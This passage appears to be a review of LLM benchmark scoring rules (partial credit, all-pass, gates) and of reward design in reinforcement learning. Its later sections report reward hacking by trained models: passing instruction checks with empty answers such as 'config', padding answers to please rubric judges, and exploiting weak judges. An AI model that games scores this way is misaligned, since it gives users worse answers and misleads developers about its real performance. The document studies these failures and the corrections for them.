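| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.8% | 40.0 | 1.6 | 41.6 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 1.0% | 33.5 | 1.2 | 34.7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3.0% | 32.5 | 1.1 | 33.6 |
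| Grok 4.6 | 1.0% | 32.2 | 2.9 | 35.1 |

With all-pass scoring, the bottom four models would score between 1.0% and 3.8%. With partial credit they score between 32.2% and 40.0%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash is clearly ahead of the other three. Its lead over Qwen 3.8 Max is 6.5 points, with a 95% interval of 3.0 to 11.0. Vrdoljak and colleagues give this clearer separation between models as their main reason for partial credit.

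Gemini 3.8 Flash still completes the whole task only about once in 26 attempts. The designers chose the final tasks because they were hard for current models, so full credit is rarer and partial credit more useful than in an easier set.

Even all-pass scoring can produce different winners, depending on how it treats repeated attempts. Over five attempts per task, Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-6 Astra earned full credit on all five attempts at 15 tasks, compared with nine for Claude Opus 5.5. A user who can run a model several times and check the results would prefer Claude Opus 5.5, while GPT-6 Astra may be better for someone who needs the first attempt to be right every time.

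### Removing the caps and gates

Caps lowered the scores of 274 runs (7.8%), and gates set the scores of another 80 (2.3%) to zero. Only 14 tasks have gates, and on those tasks the gates zeroed about one in six runs.

By Vrdoljak and colleagues' own figures, the top four models would keep their ranks without caps and gates, but the other three would not. Grok 4.6 would rise from last place to fifth, with 35.1, ahead of Qwen 3.8 Max with 34.7 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with 33.6. The paper is therefore wrong to say that the ranking would be the same without these rules. Rounding can't explain the difference, because it could change the 0.4-point gap between Grok and Qwen by at most 0.2.

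The new order is no more trustworthy than the old one, because the 95% interval for each difference between these three models includes zero. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash leads the three on full credit, Qwen 3.8 Max on the published score, and Grok 4.6 on the score without caps and gates. Listing them as tied for fifth would be more accurate.

The paper also says that caps and gates take the most points from the strongest models. Claude Opus 5.5 lost the most points, but Grok 4.6 lost as many as GPT-6 Astra, though its score was half as high. Grok lost about 8% of what it would have scored, compared with 5% for Claude Opus 5.5. Grok also failed more gates than any other model. The final scores alone don't show that Grok's position is partly due to broken rules.

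Failing a gate sometimes has almost no effect on the score. Gemini 3.8 Flash failed gates in eight runs and Qwen 3.8 Max in ten, but those runs would have scored close to zero without the gates. In other cases, a single gate has a large effect. On a task about cancelling background jobs in a program called Asynq, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.6 scored zero in every run, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 75.6%. Each task is worth one point of the benchmark score, so a faulty gate on this task alone could reorder the bottom three models.

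*SWE-Prometheus* (2026), which tests how well agents improve a project's engineering practices, also reports results with and without a gate. The gate checks for changes that break existing behaviour, and the ten models rank in the same order either way. But the gate seems to exclude failing runs rather than score them zero, and three models' scores rise slightly when it is applied. The results therefore don't show what would happen if failing runs scored zero.

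### Legal answers that are nearly complete

Few studies outside software rescore the same answers under a different rule, and such studies seem even rarer for ordinary prose. More often, a benchmark publishes both an average and an all-pass rate, which allows a similar comparison.

Drozdov, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Research Bench*, gave 13 models 413 questions about US law. Practising lawyers wrote an average of 9.4 criteria for each question, with weights from 1 to 3. These are the results for five of the models:

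| Model | Weighted score | All-pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.6% | 38.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.4% | 42.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.9% | 23.2% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 80.1% | 29.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68.0% | 12.6% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has a slightly higher weighted score than MiniMax-M3, but its all-pass rate is 6.6 points lower. It ranks sixth of the 13 models by weighted score and ninth by all-pass rate. This may be because its omissions are spread over more answers, so fewer are complete.

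The all-pass rate also includes a gate on sources. If a link in the answer is invalid or doesn't lead to the legal authority that the model cites, the whole answer fails. In 4.3% of runs, the model met every criterion and failed only this gate. Without the gate, the average all-pass rate would rise from about 27% to about 31.5%, so it rejects roughly one in seven answers that meet every criterion.

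The argument for all-pass scoring is that the lawyers considered every criterion necessary for a correct answer. But they gave some criteria three times the weight of others, and only about 41% of the failed answers missed a criterion with the top weight. The rest missed lower-weight criteria or failed the source check. An experienced lawyer might notice a missing statute and add it in a few minutes, but a client without legal training probably wouldn't know anything was missing. The all-pass score is therefore more useful for judging whether the client can rely on the answer.

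Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) shows an even larger gap on 120 legal tasks that involve documents and spreadsheets. Harvey, a legal AI company, created the tasks, and two language models judge the results. As of 19 November 2026, Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of the criteria but completed 27.1% of the tasks. Muse Ember ranked fifth by criteria met, with 95.5%, and second by tasks completed, with 25.0%.

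In this benchmark, all-pass scoring widens the gaps between the best models, whereas in ExpertCrowd-SWE it narrowed the gaps between the weaker ones. GPT-6.2 Astra met 94.6% of the criteria, 1.7 points less than Gemini 4 Argon, but its task completion rate was 10.8 points lower. Gemini's scores on the two measures are what one would expect if each task had about 35 independent criteria. Under the same assumption, a model that meets 94.6% of the criteria would complete about 14% of the tasks, close to GPT-6.2 Astra's actual 16.3%. The gap between first and second place still means little, because the standard error of a 27% pass rate on 120 tasks is about four points.

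Faulty criteria also distort the all-pass rate much more than the average share of criteria met. The current version of the benchmark leaves out 17 criteria that were impossible to meet. In the earlier version, these could have made up to 17 of the 120 tasks impossible to pass, while barely lowering the average share.

### Small gates inside a medical rubric

Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, changed a rubric and had the same judge regrade the same medical answers. They looked for criteria that bundle several requirements and split them into separate criteria. If a 6-point criterion asks for *all* of three warning signs, an answer that names two gets nothing, so the criterion works like a small all-pass rule. If the criterion asks for *at least one*, the same answer gets all 6 points. Splitting either version into three 2-point criteria would give the answer 4 points.

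On HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 medical conversations, splitting "at least one" bundles lowered the average score of the conversations that contained them by 8.2 to 15.9 points, depending on the model and the judge. Splitting "all of" bundles raised the average by 18.9 points. Both changes were in the expected direction, and the opposite directions are good evidence that the rubric's structure caused them, because a stricter judge would have lowered both averages.

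The two effects partly cancel out over the whole benchmark. When every bundle was split, the scores of six models fell by 0.6 to 2.9 points, and their order stayed the same under two judges. On a mental health benchmark, most scores rose. More than half of its "at least one" bundles were penalties, and splitting a penalty reduces the deduction for a single mistake.

Dixit and Hosseini recommend that authors write bundled requirements as separate criteria. This is good advice when each part has its own value, but bad advice when the parts are alternatives. If any one of three tests would settle a diagnosis, an answer that recommends one of them deserves full marks, and splitting the criterion would give extra marks for recommending tests the patient doesn't need. Dixit and Hosseini acknowledge that clinicians have to decide which kind of scoring is right.

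Changing the weights alone may have much less effect. *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) gives numerical accuracy and medical safety 1.25 times the weight of its other five criteria. Weighting all seven equally increased the difference between the systems it compares from 0.103 to 0.109 on a two-point scale. This is a mild test because the original weights were close to equal.

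### Good work on the wrong problem

A gate has a much larger effect when many responses are good in other ways but fail one essential requirement. *KWBench* uses 223 professional tasks to test whether models identify the kind of problem they face. In one task, a company receives a takeover offer with a 48-hour deadline. A weak response carefully calculates the company's value but doesn't address why the buyer set such a short deadline. The deadline suggests that the buyer thinks the company is worth more than the offer.

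Responses that miss such a point score zero, even though they meet about half of the other criteria. The best model passes the gate on 27.9% of the tasks and averages 22.6% overall. If its failed responses received half of the points for the other criteria, it would score roughly 59%. Responses that pass have a quality score of about 83% whichever model wrote them, so the differences between models in the final score come almost entirely from how often they pass the gate.

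In *scBench-Long*, runs with high rubric scores often failed the code check on the final answer. Only 47 of the roughly 107 runs in the top tenth by rubric score passed it. The best software to use with Claude Opus 4.8 also depended on the measure. The model had a slightly higher average rubric score with an agent program called PI, but a higher pass rate with Claude Code.

A scoring rule can also lie between partial credit and all-pass. *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (2026) grades models with the marking scheme of Vietnam's 2025 school exams. In one part of the exam, a candidate judges four statements per question. Judging all four correctly earns 1 point, but judging two correctly earns only 0.25. If two models each judge four of eight statements correctly, a model that gets all four right in one question and none in the other earns 1 point, while a model that gets two right in each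 question earns 0.5.

### How far rankings move

Most models keep roughly the same rank when a benchmark becomes stricter. In *Legal Research Bench*, the weighted scores and all-pass rates have a rank correlation of 0.94. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a benchmark of how well models use software tools, passes an answer if it covers at least 75% of the required claims. With a 50% threshold, the ranking of 20 models has a correlation of 0.965 with the original.

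These correlations are high partly because the lists include both very strong and very weak models, which any reasonable rule would rank correctly. They can hide changes in rank among models with similar scores, and buyers are often choosing between such models.

In *Hy-MultiTurn*, Ye, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested 22 model configurations on long conversations in Chinese. Weighted scores and all-pass rates were closely correlated (0.98). But Hy3, in its high-effort setting, ranked eighth by weighted score and tenth by all-pass rate, because its responses often address the request but leave out a detail. Tencent develops both Hy3 and the benchmark, which ranks models by weighted score. Ye and colleagues say they rank models this way because partial credit is easier to compare across tasks with very different numbers of criteria.

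Both of Ye and colleagues' measures include the same gates, so comparing them doesn't show how the gates affect the scores. They use gates only when one mistake makes the rest of the answer useless, such as recommending lilies, which are toxic to cats, to someone who mentioned a cat 40 turns earlier. They don't use gates for tasks with dozens of formatting rules or numbers to update, because a gate would treat one error the same as twenty.

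Some benchmarks collect enough data to compare scores with and without a gate but publish only one version. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical answer no points if it contains any listed safety error. It reports separate scores for skills such as calculation, but no overall score without the gate.

The effect is probably modest. For the 365 tasks based on real laboratory reports, the rubrics list 715 possible safety errors, and the models avoided an average of 95.5% of the penalty points. If all the errors had equal weight, the gate would give a score of zero to at most about 9% of these answers. That could still change the order of models with similar scores. The judge has already judged each answer on each criterion, so Zhao and colleagues could calculate the ungated scores without running the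 models or the judge again.

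## What happens when models are trained against each kind of score

Developers also use scores like these to train models. In *reinforcement learning*, a model writes several responses to each prompt, a program or a judge scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. Researchers call the score the *reward*, and they call it *reward hacking* when the model learns to raise the reward without doing what the developer wanted.

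Suppose the hospital trained a model on its three code checks alone. A summary in valid JSON that contained only the dosage warning would get full marks, so the model would get no additional reward for describing the trial.

### Full credit for an empty answer

IFBench has the same weakness. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark because most models had overfitted to the constraint types in IFEval. Each of its 300 prompts combines a real user's request with one or two constraints from a list of 58, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. The code checks only the constraints, so a response can get full credit without answering the request.

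In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues had three judge models rate from 1 to 10 how well each response answered the request, ignoring any added constraints. The code that checks the constraints does not measure this. Among frontier models, those that satisfied more constraints tended to get lower ratings. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered one request without a constraint by writing an explanation that the judges rated 9.33. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, it replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which passed the check but was rated 2.00.

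Every model in this comparison got high ratings without the constraints and lower ones with them, and the models with the highest constraint scores lost the most. The high ratings show that lack of knowledge doesn't explain the low ones. But the comparison doesn't show how much of the drop was avoidable, because some constraints would make anyone's answer worse, such as Pyatkin and colleagues' example of a one-sentence summary in which each word must start with the next letter of the alphabet. The judges also rated the responses against the request alone, so they may have marked down some that followed an odd rule exactly as the user wanted.

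Pyatkin and colleagues checked samples by hand to avoid prompts where a model could not satisfy both the request and the constraint. A response that must contain exactly five numbers can certainly still be a good explanation. A training experiment provides the best evidence of how often a good answer was possible.

### Training on code checks alone

Yoon and colleagues trained three small models, two of them both with and without a reasoning step, which made five configurations. The 95,373 training prompts had one to five constraints each, and the reward was the share of constraints that the response met. These are the average results on IFBench:

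| | Constraint satisfaction (0 to 100) | Quality (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.98 | 4.51 |
| Trained on code checks alone | 44.93 | 2.96 |
| Trained with the correction, CALIF | 34.64 | 4.59 |

Training on code checks alone lowered quality in all five configurations. One prompt asked the model to explain some code without repeating any word more than five times. Before training, the model's explanation passed and was rated 7. After training, it replied "config", which also passed but was rated 1.

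Quality fell by an average of 1.26 points on prompts that the models passed both before and after training. The constraints can't explain this drop, because the models had already satisfied them with better answers. Quality fell by 2.05 points on prompts that the models failed before training and passed afterwards. Some of that drop may have been unavoidable in meeting the constraints.

The reward gave credit for each constraint separately, with no gate, but the models still learned to leave out the answer because including it added nothing to the reward.

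### How CALIF works

CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following) adds a measure of how natural a response would be as an answer to the request alone. It works in four steps:

1. Before training, the original model answers each prompt twice, once with the constraints and once without.
2. A frozen copy of the original model then calculates how likely each answer is as a reply to the request alone. The measure is the average logarithm of the probability of each token, so a value closer to zero means more predictable text. The answer written with the constraints sets a lower limit, and the answer written without them sets an upper limit.
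3. During training, the frozen copy calculates the same measure for each new response.
4. A response below the lower limit gets only its code score. A response between the limits gets an extra 0.1 if it meets at least one constraint. A response above the upper limit gets zero.

If the limits come out in the wrong order, no response gets the bonus, and responses above the upper limit still get zero.

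For example, one prompt asked for an explanation of relativistic speed with an emoji after every sentence. The model trained on code checks alone wrote two sentences, the second being "Every sentence ends with an emoji." That reply had a likelihood of −5.05, compared with −0.84 for a fuller explanation from the model trained with CALIF. If the limits are −1.25 and −0.70 and both responses pass the emoji check, the short reply gets a reward of 1 and the explanation gets 1.1.

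The bonus is too small to make up for a missed constraint. With at most five constraints, each is worth at least 0.2, so the bonus only decides between responses that meet the same number. The upper limit works as a gate. Yoon and colleagues tested what happens without each part on their smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B:

| Reward | Constraint satisfaction | Quality | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
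| Before training | 22.22 | 3.98 | 485 |
| Code checks alone | 41.44 | 2.16 | 152 |
| Code checks plus a bonus that grows with likelihood | 36.78 | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower limit | 43.00 | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper limit | 30.67 | 3.51 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | 550 |

A bonus that simply grew with likelihood produced lower quality than no bonus, because the model learned to exploit this correction too, by writing long, repetitive text that was easy to predict. A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model brought quality back to 3.98, but only by preventing most of the learning, so constraint satisfaction was just 23.00.

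Across the five configurations, CALIF kept about 43% of the gain in constraint satisfaction. It also beat the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons on three rubric-based benchmarks, while training on code checks alone beat them in only 14. This is good evidence that CALIF did more than protect the rating on IFBench. But its limits come from the original model's answers, so it is better suited to preserving quality than to improving it. The largest model tested had 8 billion parameters, and the results might differ for frontier models.

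A judge can replace the likelihood measure. Using a larger model as the judge gave higher quality than CALIF in both configurations tested (5.43 against 5.23, and 5.32 against 4.95), but constraint satisfaction was two to three points lower. The quality comparison favours the judge because it used the same instructions as the final rating. CALIF takes less compute because it needs no extra model.

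### Models that learn to please a judge

Training on a judge's verdicts creates other opportunities for reward hacking. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, three frontier models checked the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. With the weak judge, all three rejected 39% of these in medicine at first and 65% by the end. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common mistake was accepting a response that met only one part of a criterion with several parts.

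A stronger judge solved only part of the problem, because the rubrics left things out. After training with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the three frontier models preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while conciseness fell by 2.91 and factual correctness by 0.85. About 90% of the rubric weight was for including something, and less than 9% was for avoiding faults or getting facts right. Mahmoud and colleagues consider this imbalance a likely cause, though they didn't test it by changing the rubrics.

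Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested a cause directly by adding a known flaw to the reward. In one experiment, responses got a bonus for praising themselves. Training without the flaw raised Qwen3-4B's score on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with it lowered the score to 36.1. Two of the eight combinations of flaw and dataset produced no hacking, perhaps because the model rarely produced the rewarded feature by chance and so had little opportunity to learn it.

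Hacking may appear only after a period of real improvement. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) scored a medical model during training with both its training judge and a stronger judge. The two scores rose together until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score began to fall while the training judge's kept rising. Leaving out a random part of each rubric at every step reduced this decline. In science, leaving out about half of the criteria raised the 8B model's average score late in training from 50.4 to 57.4, but the score still fell 16 points from its peak.

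### Why weighted sums encourage padding

The formula that combines the criteria also affects what a model learns. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and measured its coverage and appropriateness. *Coverage* is the score on detailed rubrics like those used in training. *Appropriateness* is the score on doctor-written criteria that were not used in training, such as whether the answer clearly states an emergency referral.

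| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same criteria in groups, with points only for a complete group | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a condition that voids it | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Rewritten groups with partial credit | 35.1 | 36.3 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |

When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the model trained on the weighted sum replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria. Making answers 42% shorter barely helped, so length alone doesn't explain the result.

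Grouping criteria, so that a model earns points only by meeting all of them, changes how much it gains from learning an easy one. If three criteria are worth 0.1 each in a weighted sum, learning to meet one of them always adds 0.1 to the expected reward. If the three instead form a group worth 0.3, the gain depends on how often the model meets the other two. When it meets each of them independently 20% of the time, learning the third adds 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.012. When it always meets both, learning the third adds 0.3. Grouping therefore reduces the reward for meeting easy criteria while failing the rest.

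The researchers could see this incentive before any training. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the weighted score by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9. A harmless paraphrase changed the score by about one point, so the drop from deleting the key advice was no larger than noise.

Partial credit within the rewritten groups worked about as well as strict gates, so the table doesn't show that strict gates are necessary. Appropriateness stayed far below its starting level with every reward, partly because a response could still earn more reward by doing more in other groups. With the weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine and 7.1 in dialogue but rose by 16.0 in writing, for reasons the researchers couldn't explain.

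### Evidence that rubric rewards transfer

Other studies found that training on rubrics improved results on benchmarks the model hadn't been trained on. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), Mehta, Panavas and colleagues at Surge AI trained Qwen3-4B on about 900 prompts, such as scheduling and business writing tasks. Experts wrote 10 to 40 criteria for each prompt, GPT-5-mini judged whether the response met each one, and the reward was the share it met.

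| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Unused ComplexConstraints prompts, share of criteria met | 57.9% | 73.4% |
| AdvancedIF, tasks passed | 28.2% | 36.6% |
| MultiChallenge, tasks passed | 41.1% | 51.2% |

The result on the unused prompts nearly matched the 73.9% scored by a Qwen3 model about 60 times larger that had not received this training. But the same people wrote those prompts and the training set, so the other two benchmarks are better evidence. MultiChallenge tests long conversations, although every training prompt had only one turn. In one example, a user asked for replies of at most three sentences and eight turns later requested a full camera setup. The original model wrote five sentences in all four runs, and the trained model wrote three.

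Surge AI sells expert-written rubric data, so it has a commercial interest in this result. The paper describes AdvancedIF as independently developed, but Surge AI says in a post that it helped Meta build that benchmark. MultiChallenge doesn't have this problem. The study used a single training run, and its evidence against reward hacking was a reading of sample responses, which could easily miss a gradual loss of accuracy. It also didn't train the same model on cheaper rubrics or code checks for the same prompts, so it can't show that expert writing caused the gain.

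### All-pass or partial credit as a reward

ComplexConstraints uses partial credit for training and all-pass scoring for its public benchmark. Partial credit suits training because a model learns nothing from a prompt if all its responses get the same reward. A model that meets each of 19 independent criteria 57.9% of the time would meet all of them in only about three of 100,000 attempts. In another of its training projects, Surge AI found that switching from pass/fail to partial credit raised the share of tasks that gave any training signal from 16.8% to 82.7%.

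All-pass rewards can work better than partial credit when the model succeeds often enough. *AdvancedIF* (2025) compared three rewards in otherwise similar training. The model scored 58.1 on the benchmark with the all-pass reward, 53.6 with partial credit, and 55.7 with an equal mix of the two. The researchers suggest that the all-pass reward did better because it matches how the benchmark scores responses, and because partial credit may add more noise from the judge's mistakes.

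The two findings are compatible. If a model writes 16 responses and each has a 10% chance of passing, at least one passes 81% of the time, and the model can learn from the contrast between passing and failing responses. With a 1% chance, at least one passes only 15% of the time. A developer could therefore start with partial credit and switch to an all-pass reward as the model improves, though neither study tested this.

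### Combining code, rubrics and overall quality

Since code checks and rubrics miss different things, developers can reward both. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, add a third score, in which a judge rates the whole response without a rubric. Each score is between 0 and 1, and the reward is

(rubric score + code score + α × overall score) / (2 + α).

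If a prompt has no constraint that code can check, the calculation leaves out the code score and divides by 1 + α. α gradually decreases during training, so the overall score matters less as the model improves.

They first tested whether the formula could identify the better responses in an existing set. It scored 77.0 with the rubric alone, 80.0 with the overall score alone, 84.7 with both, and 85.1 with the code score added. The code score helped most on precise instructions, where the result rose from 68.3 to 71.0.

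They then trained the same 7B model with four versions of the reward and kept everything else the same:

| Reward | IFEval | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57.1 | 50.4 |
| Overall score | 64.6 | 53.2 |
| Rubric | 64.7 | 57.9 |
| Rubric and overall score | 65.7 | 58.4 |
| Rubric, overall score and code | 69.2 | 59.3 |

Adding the code score also raised the IFBench result from 19.3 to 21.3. The gain on WritingBench was small, but writing quality didn't fall as it did when Yoon and colleagues used code checks alone. Weng and colleagues didn't train a model on the code score alone, though, so their experiment doesn't show how much harm the other two scores prevented. They averaged the scores without gates, so with α at 1, a response that fails one of three code checks loses only a ninth of the reward.

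Pyatkin and colleagues made the quality reward depend on the code checks instead. Only a response with a positive code score could gain from a high quality rating, and such a response lost half a point if its rating was low. Training on code checks alone had raised an 8B model's IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6 but lowered its score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general chat quality, from 33.5 to 21.3. With the combined reward, the model scored 30 on IFBench and 31.6 on AlpacaEval 2. This avoided most of the loss in quality but gave up most of the gain on IFBench, a trade-off similar to CALIF's.

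An extra reward can also become useless once the model has learned what it measures. In *DR Tulu* (2025), which trained a research agent, the format score reached its maximum early in training. Turning off a reward for citations halfway through raised the average result from 60.6 to 61.2.

### From training rewards to benchmarks

Models can exploit a benchmark in the same ways they exploit a reward, especially if developers train them on similar checks. A benchmark that uses only code checks should also test whether the response answers the request. A judge could apply this test as a gate, because non-answers such as "config" are easy to recognise, and then score the quality of the answers that pass. Rubrics also need criteria that penalise errors and irrelevant material, because otherwise longer answers will usually score higher.

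Designers can look for these weaknesses without training a model. They can delete the key advice from a good response, add a list of relevant terms, or reduce the response to the minimum that passes, and see how the score changes. They can also keep some criteria private. A model that improves on the public criteria but gets worse on the private ones has probably learned to exploit the score.

Other features of a good reward don't suit a benchmark. A reward only has to compare one model's responses to the same prompt, while a benchmark has to compare different models. CALIF sets its limits using the model being trained, so the same response could earn a bonus for one model and zero for another. Random changes to the rubric help during training, but a benchmark should grade every model on the same criteria. A benchmark doesn't need partial credit to give a model something to learn from, so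 designers can use all-pass scoring if users need complete answers.

A scoring rule that fails as a training reward may still rank existing models well. In these experiments, the damage appeared as a model adapted to one score during training, in one case within the first 50 steps. A weighted sum may therefore rank models fairly if none of them trained on anything like it. It is risky to assume this for IFBench, because Pyatkin and colleagues released training constraints and code with the benchmark, and the developers of the open OLMo 3 models included this kind of task in their training. In all three pairs of OLMo 3 models that Yoon and colleagues compared, the version after reinforcement learning satisfied more constraints but gave worse answers than the version before it.
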